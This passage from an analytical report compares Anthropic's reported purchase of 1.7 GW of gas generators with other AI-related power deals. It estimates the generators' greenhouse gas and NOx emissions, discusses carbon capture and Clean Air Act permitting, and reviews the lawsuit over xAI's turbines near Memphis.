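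Elon Musk also bought APR Energy, which owns more than 1 GW of trailer-mounted gas and diesel turbines. He did not announce the purchase, which became public through a Federal Trade Commission document, according to *Elon Musk spent estimated $1 billion on an energy company* (Morales, 2026). If this purchase was separate from the two in SpaceX's filing, the three total about $3.9 billion, more than Anthropic's $3.4 billion.

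The APR deal could overlap with the April agreement, since both involve mobile turbines and SpaceX did not name the seller. But SpaceX described a purchase of equipment, not of a company, and the price of that purchase was twice the estimate for APR. Either way, none of the three deals alone is larger than Anthropic's.

### A larger order from Doosan

In March 2026 an unnamed US company ordered seven 380 MW gas turbines from Doosan, a South Korean manufacturer, for its data centers. Enerdata's *Doosan Energy will supply 2.7 GW of gas turbines* gives their total capacity as 2,660 MW, which is 56% more than that of Anthropic's generators. Doosan will deliver one turbine a month from May 2029.

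The buyer was probably xAI. Musk confirmed in January that xAI had bought five turbines of the same size (Asia Business Daily, *Musk Personally Confirms*). Asia Business Daily's later article *Doosan Enerbility Rises 3% on First U.S. Steam Turbine Order* reports that Doosan has agreed to supply 12 gas turbines for xAI. The seven from March would account for the increase.

SpaceX's $925 million of turbine agreements may be the same order. SpaceX signed them in the same quarter, and at one turbine a month Doosan would deliver the seventh in November 2029, which fits "through 2029". That would make the price per kilowatt:

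$925 million ÷ 2,660,000 kW = $348

Anthropic is reportedly paying almost six times as much per kilowatt as SpaceX. Part of the difference would come from the installation work included in Anthropic's deal, and part from the size of the machines, since one 380 MW turbine replaces about 150 piston engines of 2.5 MW. SpaceX would also wait longer, with the first of its seven turbines arriving after OnePWR's last generators if both schedules hold.

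SpaceX's filing also suggests that the Doosan order did not cost more than Anthropic's. The company reported no other material change in its unconditional purchase obligations that quarter, and a $3.4 billion turbine contract should have been reported as one. It might not have been if SpaceX was free to cancel it.

### Larger projects that belong to other companies

The developer American Intelligence and Power ordered 2 GW of gas generator sets from Caterpillar for the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Anthropic is renting computing capacity from Nscale. Caterpillar announced the order in January 2026, with deliveries planned from September 2026 to August 2027. The price is not public, but the order would have cost more than Anthropic's $3.4 billion purchase if the price was above $1,700 per kilowatt.

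The developer is not an AI lab, so its order doesn't contradict the narrower version of the FT's claim. The broader version is less certain, because Nscale announced in March that it was buying American Intelligence and Power. Nscale rents out AI computing, and many people would call it an AI company.

Google, which also develops AI, spent more than Anthropic to secure power, but it bought a company rather than equipment. Its parent, Alphabet, agreed in December 2025 to pay $4.75 billion in cash, and take on debt, for Intersect, an energy developer with employees and projects under development.

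Entergy, the local utility, will own the three gas plants for Meta's large data center in northeast Louisiana, and Meta pays through a long-term electricity contract. State regulators approved the plants in August 2025, with a combined capacity of about 2.26 GW and an estimated cost of $3.2 billion.

Oracle has signed at least two large agreements for on-site gas power. The power company VoltaGrid announced in October 2025 that it would supply Oracle with 2.3 GW from gas generators. In April 2026 Bloom Energy announced that Oracle intended to buy up to 2.8 GW of its fuel cells and had contracted for 1.2 GW. The fuel cells make electricity from natural gas without burning it. The full 2.8 GW would cost $5.6 billion at Anthropic's price per kilowatt. Oracle is mainly a software and cloud company, so whether Anthropic's purchase is the largest may also depend on whether Oracle counts as an "AI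 company".

Stargate, OpenAI's data center program, also uses gas. At Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, the developer Crusoe planned a gas plant of about 360 MW. Its campus in Shackelford County will have at least 2.1 GW of piston engines, but another company, Vantage Data Centers, is developing that campus. Some of those engines may also count toward Oracle's VoltaGrid contract, because Oracle supplies computing to OpenAI.

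| Buyer or user | Capacity | Price | Owner of the equipment | Latest known status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, OnePWR's orders | 1.7 GW | $3.4 billion | Anthropic | Agreed September 2026 |
| SpaceX, mobile turbines | Not disclosed | $2.0 billion | SpaceX | Closing expected May 2026 |
| SpaceX, additional turbines | Not disclosed | $925 million | SpaceX | Agreements run through 2029 |
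| Probably xAI, seven Doosan turbines | 2.66 GW | Not disclosed | Probably SpaceX | Deliveries from May 2029 |
| Elon Musk, APR Energy | Over 1 GW | About $1 billion (estimate) | APR Energy | Bought by July 2026 |
| American Intelligence and Power | 2 GW | Not disclosed | The developer | Deliveries planned to August 2027 |
| Google, Intersect | Several GW of projects | $4.75 billion plus debt | Google, through Intersect | Completed |
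| Meta, Louisiana plants | 2.26 GW | $3.2 billion | Entergy | Approved August 2025 |
| Oracle, gas generators | 2.3 GW | Not disclosed | VoltaGrid | Announced October 2025 |
| Oracle, Bloom fuel cells | Up to 2.8 GW | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 1.2 GW contracted by April 2026 |
| OpenAI, Shackelford County | At least 2.1 GW | Not disclosed | No report of OpenAI owning it | Planned |

The SpaceX purchase for $925 million and the Doosan order may be the same deal.

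Other large announcements are less like an equipment purchase by an AI lab. Boom Supersonic's *Baker Hughes Secures 1.21 Gigawatt Generator Order* (2026) mentions 1.21 GW of turbines for Crusoe, which builds data centers. *One Nuclear Signs Deal for 2.88-GW Gas-Fired Plant* (Proctor, 2026) reports that One Nuclear, an energy developer, has a binding letter of intent for the site of a 2.88 GW gas plant in Louisiana, but this doesn't show that anyone has ordered the generators.

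### Does the claim hold?

The FT's claim is correct if purchases are ranked by price and only AI labs count as buyers. Anthropic's lead over SpaceX could shrink if the comparison covered only machines, because its $3.4 billion includes some installation work. SpaceX's $2.0 billion purchase would be larger only if that work made up more than $1.4 billion, or 41%, of Anthropic's price.

SpaceX may also have made a bigger purchase since May 7, the last date its filing covers. 10/12 Industry Report's *SpaceX turns increasingly to natural gas to provide AI power needs*, summarizing the Wall Street Journal, says the company's data center power capacity could grow from about 2 GW to 10 GW or more by the end of 2027. SpaceX also plans a data center and gas plant at Starbase, Texas. The first phase would cost $24 billion, according to ServerNews' *SpaceXAI планирует построить в Техасе ЦОД и газовую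 электростанцию за $24 миллиарда* (2026), and the city will consider tax breaks for the project on December 9. Most of the $24 billion would presumably go to computing, but the power plant alone could require a very large equipment order.

Some coverage exaggerated the claim. Chang dropped the word "known", which extended the claim to contracts that aren't public. Hong's headline called the deal "the largest of its kind" without specifying the kind. In the article, he called it the largest "direct investment" in power generation equipment by an AI company. Because he left out "single", the comparison could include all of SpaceX's turbine purchases combined, which may total more than Anthropic's.

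### What sets Anthropic's route apart

Most AI companies pay for power without owning the generators. A utility can build the plant and recover the cost through its rates, as Entergy is doing for Meta. The Information reports that once regulators approve such spending, utilities can charge a guaranteed return over the 20 to 30 years a project lasts. This gives them a strong incentive to build.

A power company can also build a plant for one customer. Williams, a gas pipeline operator, has $5.1 billion in projects that will supply data centers directly, including a gas plant for Meta's Socrates project in Ohio. Williams earns money from the plant as well as from transporting gas.

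Anthropic's landlord or cloud supplier usually provides its power. Its contract with SpaceX covers roughly 325,000 Nvidia chips, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), and SpaceX provides the electricity. SpaceX signed that contract three days after agreeing to buy the $2.0 billion of mobile turbines, so Anthropic may already be using computing that depends on them.

SpaceX is the clearest exception among AI developers. It owns generators, data centers and chips, and Vaughan's *SpaceX Lays Groundwork For Turbine-Blade Factory to Solve Data Center Power Crunch* reports signs that Musk plans to make some of the most complex turbine parts himself. Anthropic's approach is unusual in a different way, because it would own generators but lease the data centers they supply.

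US policy may push more companies to arrange their own power supply. According to Enerdata, the administration announced in February 2026 that major technology companies must build their own power plants for data centers, to limit electricity costs for other consumers. The announcement didn't include company names or details of how this would work, so it is weak evidence for why Anthropic bought generators seven months later.

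### What does ownership gain?

A company that owns its generators doesn't depend on a developer's ability to borrow. Around the end of 2025, energy executives told The Information that they were avoiding customers with "x" or "Open" in their names, or with less than excellent credit, when negotiating expensive projects. They evidently meant xAI and OpenAI, but lenders could have similar doubts about Anthropic, which is only a few years old.

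Owning the generators also means Anthropic doesn't pay a developer's profit. Suppose a developer needed a 13% return on $3.4 billion over 15 years, while Anthropic needed 10%. The developer would have to collect about $526 million a year to cover the equipment, compared with $447 million for Anthropic. Ownership would therefore save $79 million a year, or about $7 per MWh at an 80% load factor.

A long-term contract may be no more flexible than buying the generators. Payments of $526 million a year for fifteen years total $7.9 billion, and a customer that leaves early usually owes most of the remaining payments. An owner can sell the generators, though perhaps at a loss.

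### What does it risk?

An owner bears the cost when its plant performs badly. Under a power contract, the developer normally has to repair the generators at its own expense and may owe a penalty. If Anthropic's plant failed to power 1% of the 1.13 GW of computing it could support, Anthropic would lose about 11 MW of computing, which costs $184 million a year at the price it is paying Nscale. That is more than twice the $79 million saved by not paying a developer's profit.

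Penalties in a power contract would rarely cover a loss of that size, so a developer's main advantage is its experience. Anthropic could get some of that experience by hiring an operator, as SpaceX did when it bought turbines with a service agreement.

A company that owns generators still has to secure fuel for them. SpaceX warned investors that its growth depends on affordable gas and available turbines, according to The Motley Fool's *Elon Musk Discreetly Bought a $1 Billion Gas Turbine Company*. SpaceX also expects to need more grid electricity, even with its large turbine fleet.

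An owner can also face legal trouble that a customer would normally leave to the developer, such as the lawsuit over xAI's turbines near Memphis. Anthropic could hire another company to run the plant and hold its permits, but it would still lose the power if a court ordered the generators to stop.

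## How much would the generators add to greenhouse gas emissions?

The generators would emit about 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 80% output, or 4.0 million at 60%. Per unit of electricity, they would emit 29% more than the US grid average but less than half as much as coal. Methane from the engines and the gas supply would raise the yearly total at 80% output to the equivalent of 7.0 million to 8.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, based on methane's warming effect over 100 years. These are estimates, because neither Anthropic nor OnePWR has published a figure. The purchase would probably add only part of these emissions, since another company might otherwise have bought and run the same machines.

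### Carbon dioxide from burning the gas

Almost all the carbon in natural gas leaves the engine as carbon dioxide, so emissions depend on how much gas the generators burn. EPA's *GHG Emission Factors Hub* (2025), a reference list from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives 53.06 kilograms of carbon dioxide per million Btu. At a heat rate of 8.5 million Btu per MWh:

8.5 × 53.06 kg = 451 kg, or about 0.45 tonnes per MWh

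11.9 million MWh × 0.451 tonnes = 5.4 million tonnes a year at 80% output

8.9 million MWh × 0.451 tonnes = 4.0 million tonnes a year at 60% output

An estimate for other data centers gives a similar result. The campaign group Stand.earth (2026) calculated that three gas projects for Microsoft, with a combined capacity of 4.75 GW, could emit 15.52 million tonnes a year. At the same rate, 1.7 GW of capacity would emit 5.6 million tonnes.

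### Methane from the engines

Natural gas is mostly methane, which traps far more heat than carbon dioxide but breaks down in the air within a decade or so. To add up emissions of the two gases, scientists express methane as the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming over a chosen period. EPA counts a tonne of methane as 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 100 years, a value from a 2013 report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The same report gives a value of 84 tonnes over 20 years.

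Some methane passes through an engine without burning, which is called methane slip. Most large gas engines are "lean-burn", meaning they mix the gas with much more air than it needs to burn. This keeps the flame cooler and reduces nitrogen oxides, but the flame can go out near the cold cylinder walls. Some gas also gets trapped in narrow gaps around the piston. The unburned gas then leaves with the exhaust. The catalysts that operators install to remove carbon monoxide destroy little methane at normal exhaust temperatures.

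Caterpillar (2025) publishes maximum emissions for its 2.5 MW G3520H engine. At full load the exhaust contains up to 2.25 grams of hydrocarbons per horsepower-hour, of which 0.31 grams are not methane:

(2.25 − 0.31) grams × 3,477 horsepower ÷ 2,490 kilowatts = 2.7 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 2.7 kg per MWh

That is about 1.8% of the methane in the fuel, based on the gas composition that Caterpillar lists for the same engine.

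Federal reporting rules for the oil and gas industry use a higher default for methane emissions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Table W-7 to Subpart W of Part 98* (2024) lists 0.522 kg of methane per million Btu of fuel for a four-stroke lean-burn engine. At the assumed heat rate, this is 4.4 kg per MWh, or about 3% of the methane in the fuel.

Field measurements are closer to the federal default. *Methane Emissions from Natural Gas Compression Operations* describes a three-week study of gas compressors at 24 sites in Texas, New Mexico and the northern plains. Methane slip from the lean-burn engines was 6% below the factor EPA had proposed, or 23% below it when outliers are excluded. If the proposed factor was the same as the final one, the engines released the equivalent of 3.4 to 4.2 kg of methane per MWh.

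Caterpillar's engine could still emit less per MWh than those in the study, which were probably smaller and in many cases older. The company's maximum for carbon dioxide works out to 0.55 tonnes per MWh, about a fifth more than the engine could produce at its stated fuel use, so its maximum for hydrocarbons may also be too high. But PTAC (2023), a Canadian petroleum research organization, warns that operators cannot reproduce a manufacturer's test conditions in the field, so emissions could also be higher than the company's figure. A range of 2.7 to 4.4 kg per MWh allows for both possibilities.

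Individual engines vary much more than this. *Methane Exhaust Measurements at Gathering Compressor Stations in the United States* reports that 63 lean-burn engines released an average of 5.62 kg of methane an hour, with a range of 0.3 to 12.6 kg. *Total Methane and CO2 Emissions from Liquefied Natural Gas Carrier Ships* reports slip of 8% in one of a ship's generator engines and 16% in another of the same model. Ship engines are a poor guide to a power plant because many can also burn oil and often run at low load, when slip tends to be worse. Caterpillar's figures for the G3520H hardly change between half and full load.

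If Anthropic bought gas turbines instead, methane slip would almost disappear. The federal default for a turbine is 0.004 kg per million Btu, less than a hundredth of the figure for a lean-burn engine. *On the climate benefit of a coal-to-gas shift*, a study of German power plants, cites values from 0.005% to 0.4% of the fuel, all well below the engine estimates. Titan 350 turbines would burn more gas than the engines and emit about 6.0 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at 80% output, but their total greenhouse gas emissions, including methane, would be slightly lower.

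### Leaks before the gas reaches the site

Wells, processing plants and pipelines also leak methane. The usual estimate for the United States is 2.3% of gas production, which *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) takes partly from a 2018 study led by Ramón Alvarez. The uncertainty in that study's methane total gives a range of about 2.0% to 2.7%. Alvarez and colleagues found emissions about 60% higher than in EPA's inventory, which implies that the agency's figure was near 1.4%.

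A power plant connected to a large pipeline avoids leaks from local gas mains, but this makes little difference. *Cost-effective Planning of Decarbonized Power-Gas Infrastructure* (2023) attributes 96% of the losses to stages before the gas reaches those mains. The source of the gas matters more, because some producing areas leak much more than others. Leakage could also rise if companies make fewer repairs as the Trump administration weakens federal methane rules, a rollback discussed in a podcast from the University of Pennsylvania's Kleinman Center.

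The generators would use about 150 kg of methane per MWh. Leakage of 1.4% to 2.7% would add 2.1 to 4.0 kg per MWh, about as much as the engines' own slip. The table shows the result in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year.

| Source | 80% output | 60% output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide from burning gas | 5.4 | 4.0 |
| Methane slip, 100-year value | 0.9–1.5 | 0.7–1.1 |
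| Leaks in the gas supply, 100-year value | 0.7–1.3 | 0.5–1.0 |
| **Total, 100-year value** | **7.0–8.2** | **5.2–6.2** |
| Methane slip, 20-year value | 2.7–4.4 | 2.0–3.3 |
| Leaks in the gas supply, 20-year value | 2.1–4.0 | 1.6–3.0 |
| **Total, 20-year value** | **10.2–13.9** | **7.6–10.4** |

Some columns do not add up exactly because of rounding. The totals are also about 0.1 million tonnes too high because EPA's carbon dioxide factor assumes that all the fuel burns.

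The choice of whether to measure methane's warming over 20 or 100 years changes the result more than any uncertainty about the engines. The 100-year value is standard in company and government reports, but the 20-year value is more useful for judging how much the generators would warm the climate during their working life.

### Comparison with other power sources

The next table shows what other sources would emit to produce the same 11.9 million MWh, excluding methane. The 2023 figures for coal and existing gas plants come from the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *How much carbon dioxide is produced per kilowatthour of U.S. electricity generation?*, and the 2023 grid averages come from EPA's *Summary Data* (2025). The combined-cycle figure assumes a heat rate of 6.5 million Btu per MWh.

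| Source | Tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh | Million tonnes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US coal plants | 1.05 | 12.5 |
| Anthropic's generators | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| US gas plants, average | 0.44 | 5.2 |
| US grid, average | 0.35 | 4.2 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | 0.34 | 4.1 |
| Texas grid, average | 0.33 | 4.0 |

The generators would emit about as much carbon dioxide per MWh as the typical US gas plant, but a new combined-cycle plant would emit about a quarter less. Counting methane widens that gap because the combined-cycle plant burns less gas and releases almost no unburned methane. If 2.3% of the gas leaks from the supply chain and methane is weighted by its warming effect over 100 years, the generators would have 49% to 60% more climate impact per MWh than the combined-cycle plant.

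Methane also reduces the engines' advantage over coal. Counting methane's warming effect over 20 years, the engines' emissions could reach the equivalent of 1.16 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, more than the carbon dioxide from a coal plant. But this comparison understates coal's emissions because it leaves out the methane that coal mines release.

The 5.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equal 0.35% of the 1.53 billion tonnes that US power plants emitted in 2023. They also equal the yearly emissions of about 1.2 million cars, based on Grist's figure of 4.4 tonnes per car.

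### What did the purchase itself change?

If Anthropic owns and runs the generators, all 5.4 million tonnes count as its emissions for accounting purposes. The purchase itself could have caused much lower emissions. Estimating them requires comparing emissions with the purchase to what they would have been without it.

If Anthropic had not bought the generators, they would probably have burned gas at another site. They were already on order, and other data center developers want similar equipment. Grist describes a Meta site in Texas with 813 small generators and a developer that plans to install hundreds of engines. OnePWR could have looked for another customer, or, if it had lost the order, Caterpillar could have sold the machines to someone else in its queue.

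But OnePWR didn't have enough money to complete the order, and few companies can spend $3.4 billion on generators. Without Anthropic, the machines might have arrived later, or gone to several smaller buyers that used some only for backup.

If there was a 75% chance that other buyers would have run the generators just as much, the purchase would have caused an expected 25% of the emissions, or about 1.3 million tonnes a year. The 75% is only an illustration, and the real chance may be higher while factories are sold out.

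Over time, Anthropic's purchase could lead manufacturers to build more generators. A company that would otherwise have bought these machines now has to order new ones, and manufacturers expand when they expect such orders to continue. Anthropic's purchase is too small to explain Caterpillar's current expansion, but large buyers together make that expansion profitable. The purchase therefore probably adds little to emissions at first and more once manufacturers can produce more generators.

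How much the generators add to emissions also depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. Under its original plan to buy electricity from OnePWR, the same machines would have produced the same emissions, so the purchase added none unless the order for the machines would otherwise have fallen through. A new combined-cycle plant would have emitted about 1.3 million tonnes a year less. If Anthropic had waited for grid power, the site would have emitted nothing in the meantime, although some customers might have used another company's data centers instead.

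Anthropic could still bear some responsibility even if its purchase is estimated to cause few additional emissions. Every buyer in the queue could argue that someone else would have taken its place, yet the generators would still emit millions of tonnes. Attributing the emissions to whoever runs the generators avoids this problem. Anthropic would also decide how many hours they run and whether to replace them when cleaner power becomes available, and those decisions would affect emissions even if another company would otherwise have bought the generators.

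### The national estimate

*The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026) counted 74 gas plants planned for US data centers, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. It estimated that the plants could emit 662 million short tons (about 600 million tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year, more than California, France or Australia emitted in 2023. The Environmental Integrity Project, which published the study, is a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter pollution controls.

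For plants with air permit applications, the researchers used the emissions in the permit documents, which assume the equipment runs at its maximum allowed capacity. For the others, they multiplied the plant's capacity by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an emissions factor for the type of machine. The factors are 0.49 short tons per MWh for piston engines, 0.43 for combined-cycle plants and 0.66 for simple gas turbines. The researchers assumed a plant would use simple turbines unless the developer had announced something else.

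This method gives an upper limit on emissions. With the engine factor, Anthropic's 1.7 GW would emit 6.6 million tonnes a year, almost a quarter more than at 80% output. Many of the plants may also never open. Projects that had not applied for a permit by the end of April 2026 account for 58% of the estimated emissions, and only four were under construction.

The estimate is too low in one respect, because it leaves out leaks from the gas supply. The factor for piston engines, 0.44 tonnes per MWh, also appears to include little or no unburned methane from the exhaust, since it is slightly lower than the carbon dioxide estimate for Anthropic's generators.

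A Bloomberg analysis republished by Fortune (2026) estimates that 126 GW of planned on-site gas plants could raise US power emissions by 20%. Bird and colleagues' total equals about 39% of US power emissions. Their estimate is 1.7 times as high per gigawatt because Bloomberg assumes that plants run less. Grist cites a much smaller figure from Cornell University researchers, who expect the AI build-out to add as much as 44 million tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2030.

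None of the 74 plants carries OnePWR's name. Anthropic's generators could still be meant for one of them, so it would be wrong to add the generators' emissions to the national total.

### The carbon capture plan

In March 2026, six months before the reported sale, Caterpillar (2026) announced a plan with OnePWR and Vero3, a carbon storage company, to build gas power plants that capture their carbon dioxide. The companies expected to launch the first project, a 500 MW site, during 2026. OnePWR would build, own and run the plant. Caterpillar would lead the early engineering of the capture system, and Vero3 would own the capture and storage equipment and handle the tax credits. The announcement confirms that OnePWR and Caterpillar were working together, but it does not mention the orders that Anthropic took over.

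The companies did not name a capture technology. The most established method for exhaust gas is to cool it and pass it through a tower, where a liquid containing chemicals called amines absorbs the carbon dioxide. A second tower heats the liquid to about 250°F, which releases the carbon dioxide and lets the plant reuse the liquid. Compressors then squeeze the carbon dioxide until it is dense enough to inject into deep rock.

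Carbon dioxide is harder to capture from engine exhaust than from coal exhaust because it is more dilute. Based on the fuel use and exhaust flow on Caterpillar's data sheet, it makes up a little under 6% of the G3520H's exhaust, compared with roughly 13% at a coal plant, so the equipment has to handle more gas for each tonne it captures. The engine's exhaust also contains nearly 10% oxygen, which gradually breaks down the amines used for capture.

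Carbon capture takes a lot of energy, most of it as heat. It typically requires 3.5 gigajoules per tonne, so capturing 90% of one engine's carbon dioxide would take about 3.6 gigajoules an hour. Cooling the exhaust to 248°F would recover about 3.9 gigajoules an hour, so waste heat could in theory meet the whole requirement, but a real system would lose some of it. Fans, pumps and compressors might use another 150 to 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity per tonne, or 6% to 8% of the plant's output. At a 500 MW site, that would leave 30 to 40 MW less for the data center.

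A 500 MW plant at 80% output would emit about 1.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and capturing 90% of it would store 1.4 million tonnes. But the amines used to capture carbon dioxide do not absorb methane, so when unburned methane in the exhaust and leaks from the gas supply are included, capture would reduce the plant's total greenhouse impact by about 59% to 69%, using methane's 100-year warming potential.

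Trellis' *What the rise of natural gas-powered data centers means for emission-reduction pledges* describes Google as the only major cloud company so far to use carbon capture directly on emissions from gas.

No published source shows that Anthropic took over the carbon capture plan. Stan's account of the deal includes the generators and their installation, but no capture equipment or storage rights. The March announcement named no customer or site, and under the plan OnePWR would have owned the generators, but it has since sold the ones in this deal. OnePWR could still build the 500 MW project with other equipment, and Anthropic could hire Vero3 or a competitor to capture its emissions. Capture at a 500 MW site would cover less than a third of the 1.7 GW.

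## What would the generators do to local air, and what permits do they need?

The generators would emit about 8,000 tonnes of nitrogen oxides a year at 80% output, or about 1,100 tonnes if catalysts cleaned the exhaust. Either way, a site with all 1.7 GW of generators would need a federal air permit before construction. Nobody can estimate the health effects without a site, because they depend on the wind, existing pollution and how many people live nearby. The closest precedent is near Memphis, where xAI powered its data centers with dozens of gas turbines that had no air permits. Anthropic pays for computing there. In October 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a lawsuit over the turbines.

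### Pollutants in the exhaust

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) form when nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine in a hot flame. One of them, nitrogen dioxide, irritates the airways and may contribute to asthma, according to the NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) against xAI. In sunlight, NOx react with organic vapors to form ozone, which aggravates lung disease.

Carbon monoxide and formaldehyde come from partly burned gas. Carbon monoxide reduces how much oxygen the blood can carry. Formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, forms midway through the burning of methane and remains if the flame goes out too early. Piston engines emit more formaldehyde and unburned methane than turbines do.

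Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometers across and can reach deep into the lungs. Exposure increases the risk of heart attacks and early death. A gas engine emits some particles directly, partly from its lubricating oil. More form downwind when nitrogen oxides (NOx) from the exhaust react with ammonia in the air.

### How catalysts clean the exhaust

An oxidation catalyst is a honeycomb coated with metals such as platinum. As exhaust passes through it, carbon monoxide and formaldehyde react with leftover oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water.

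Removing NOx takes a different process, selective catalytic reduction (SCR). The operator sprays ammonia or urea into the exhaust, and the ammonia reacts with NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water. Excess ammonia escapes and can form fine particles. Both types of catalyst work poorly until the exhaust heats them.

Turbine operators can also inject water to cool the flame, but this usually reduces NOx less than SCR does. None of the coverage of Anthropic's purchase mentions exhaust treatment.

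### How much NOx would the generators emit?

Caterpillar offers its G3520H engine with a NOx rating of 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour before any exhaust treatment. With SCR, an engine can reach about 0.07 grams, a limit that regulators in California's San Joaquin Valley have applied to new gas engines. One MWh equals 1,341 horsepower-hours:

11.9 million MWh × 1,341 × 0.5 grams = about 8,000 tonnes a year

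11.9 million MWh × 1,341 × 0.07 grams = about 1,100 tonnes a year

At 60% output, the totals would be about 6,000 and 840 tonnes. Alternator losses would add about 4% to each figure. If Anthropic bought turbines with modern low-emission burners, their emissions without SCR would probably fall between the high and low estimates.

### Federal review of major sources

Under the Clean Air Act, a company must get a permit before it builds a major source of pollution. The NAACP cites a threshold of 250 short tons (227 tonnes) a year of a regulated pollutant in areas that meet federal air standards. The company must use computer modeling to show that the plant won't push pollution above those standards. It must also meet emission limits based on the "best available control technology", which regulators choose case by case after considering cost and energy use. The public can comment before the regulator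 decides.

The threshold applies to what a plant could emit, normally assuming it runs at full output all year. At 0.5 grams per horsepower-hour, a 2.5 MW engine could emit 16 short tons of NOx a year, so 16 engines would exceed the threshold. With SCR, it would take 111 engines to exceed it. A site with all 680 engines could emit about six times the threshold even with SCR.

Stricter rules apply where the air already violates a standard. The threshold falls to as little as 10 tons in the areas with the worst ozone, and the company must offset its emissions with reductions from other sources.

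Formaldehyde and other hazardous pollutants have separate major-source thresholds of 10 tons a year for any one pollutant or 25 tons a year for all of them combined. An untreated 2.5 MW lean-burn engine would emit about 5 tons of formaldehyde a year, based on EPA's standard emission factor, so three such engines would make a site a major source.

A major-source permit can take less than a year to get. MZX Tech, an xAI subsidiary, applied for one in August 2025 and received it in March 2026, according to the NAACP's *Brief in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Anthropic could therefore get a permit before most of its generators arrive if it chose a site soon and the review went smoothly.

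### Federal standards for engines and turbines

Federal standards also limit emissions from individual machines. New large gas engines can emit up to 1.0 gram of NOx and 2.0 grams of carbon monoxide per horsepower-hour. At a major source of hazardous pollutants, a new lean-burn engine must also cut carbon monoxide by 93% or keep formaldehyde below 14 parts per million. Meeting this requirement usually takes an oxidation catalyst. The G3520H's NOx rating is half the federal limit, so a major-source permit would probably be the stricter requirement.

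EPA finalized new standards for turbines on January 15, 2026. Under them, a turbine on a trailer can still count as stationary, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. A separate federal standard limits formaldehyde emissions from turbines at major sources.

### State permits in Texas

States issue most air permits, including many that federal law requires, and usually also require permits for smaller plants. In Texas, a company can apply to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality for a standard permit, which has preset conditions, or for a permit that the agency writes for the site. The standard permit is faster to get, but a major source can't use it.

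The limits also depend on where in Texas the generators are. Under the standard permit for power generation that took effect in 2007, small generators that run more than 300 hours a year can emit up to 0.14 pounds of NOx per MWh (about 0.05 grams per horsepower-hour) in the east of the state and 3.11 pounds (about 1.05 grams) in the west. An engine rated at 0.5 grams could therefore qualify in west Texas without SCR, but even one rated at 0.07 grams would exceed the limit in the east.

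### Can a company avoid the review?

A company may be able to keep each plant below the threshold by placing its generators at distant sites. Dividing a single campus into several plants shouldn't work, because regulators normally count equipment together if it belongs to the same type of industry, sits on the same or neighboring land and is under common control. To keep each site below the NOx threshold, Anthropic would have to spread 1.7 GW of engines over at least seven sites with SCR, or 46 without it.

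Another way to seek an exemption is to call the generators temporary. Federal rules treat some portable engines like construction equipment if they stay in one place for no more than 12 months. Replacing one with another that does the same job does not restart the 12-month limit. Anthropic would struggle to use this exemption for generators meant to power a data center for years.

### xAI's turbines near Memphis

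xAI opened its first Colossus data center in southwest Memphis in September 2024 and started its gas turbines before applying for air permits. The county health department later approved 15 turbines there, according to 512 Pixels' *‘Memphis Community Against Pollution’ Launching Air Quality Tests*.

xAI put the turbines for Colossus 2 across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality told the company that the turbines did not need permits. It considered them "mobile" because they would stay on trailers, and "temporary" because each would be there for less than 12 months. xAI had 18 turbines on site by the end of August, 27 by December and 69 by July 2026. The plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* by Earthjustice,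 one of the legal groups representing the NAACP.

Of the first 27 turbines, only the 14 smallest, made by Caterpillar's Solar Turbines, had SCR. The larger ones used water injection. The NAACP's engineering expert calculated that the 27 turbines could emit 1,733 short tons of NOx a year, more than twice as much as the next largest industrial source in the Memphis area. Six more turbines raised the figure to 2,508 tons. By November the alleged total exceeded 5,000 tons of NOx, plus 47 tons of formaldehyde, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

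MZX Tech's March 2026 permit covers a separate fleet of 41 permanent turbines. The table compares the Southaven plants with Anthropic's generators, assuming that each runs at full output all year.

| Plant | Tonnes of NOx a year per MW |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's generators without SCR | 5.9 |
| xAI's first 27 temporary turbines | 3.2 |
| Anthropic's generators with SCR | 0.8 |
| xAI's 41 permanent turbines | 0.3 |

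Without SCR, Anthropic's generators would emit almost twice as much NOx per MW as the turbines that led to the lawsuit. The permanent turbines show that a plant can emit much less than the estimate for engines with SCR.

On July 30 the state set a schedule for removing xAI's temporary turbines, as Rozier (2026) reports in *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*. It allowed 13 of them to stay beyond 12 months, three by up to five months, because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines. The last must stop by July 14, 2027.

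### The lawsuit and xAI's defense

The NAACP sued xAI and MZX Tech in April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens enforce the law. The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines until they have permits, order pollution controls and impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues. The court postponed the August hearing on that request, according to a news item on the online brokerage Webull.

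xAI argued that the turbines were mobile and temporary and that it had relied on the state's written opinion. It also challenged the NAACP's right to sue and claimed that citizen suits under the Act are unconstitutional. The NAACP replied that "mobile sources" are vehicles and similar machines that pollute while moving, and that Mississippi's rules contain no exemption for temporary equipment. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds, and xAI had laid concrete pads to support them.

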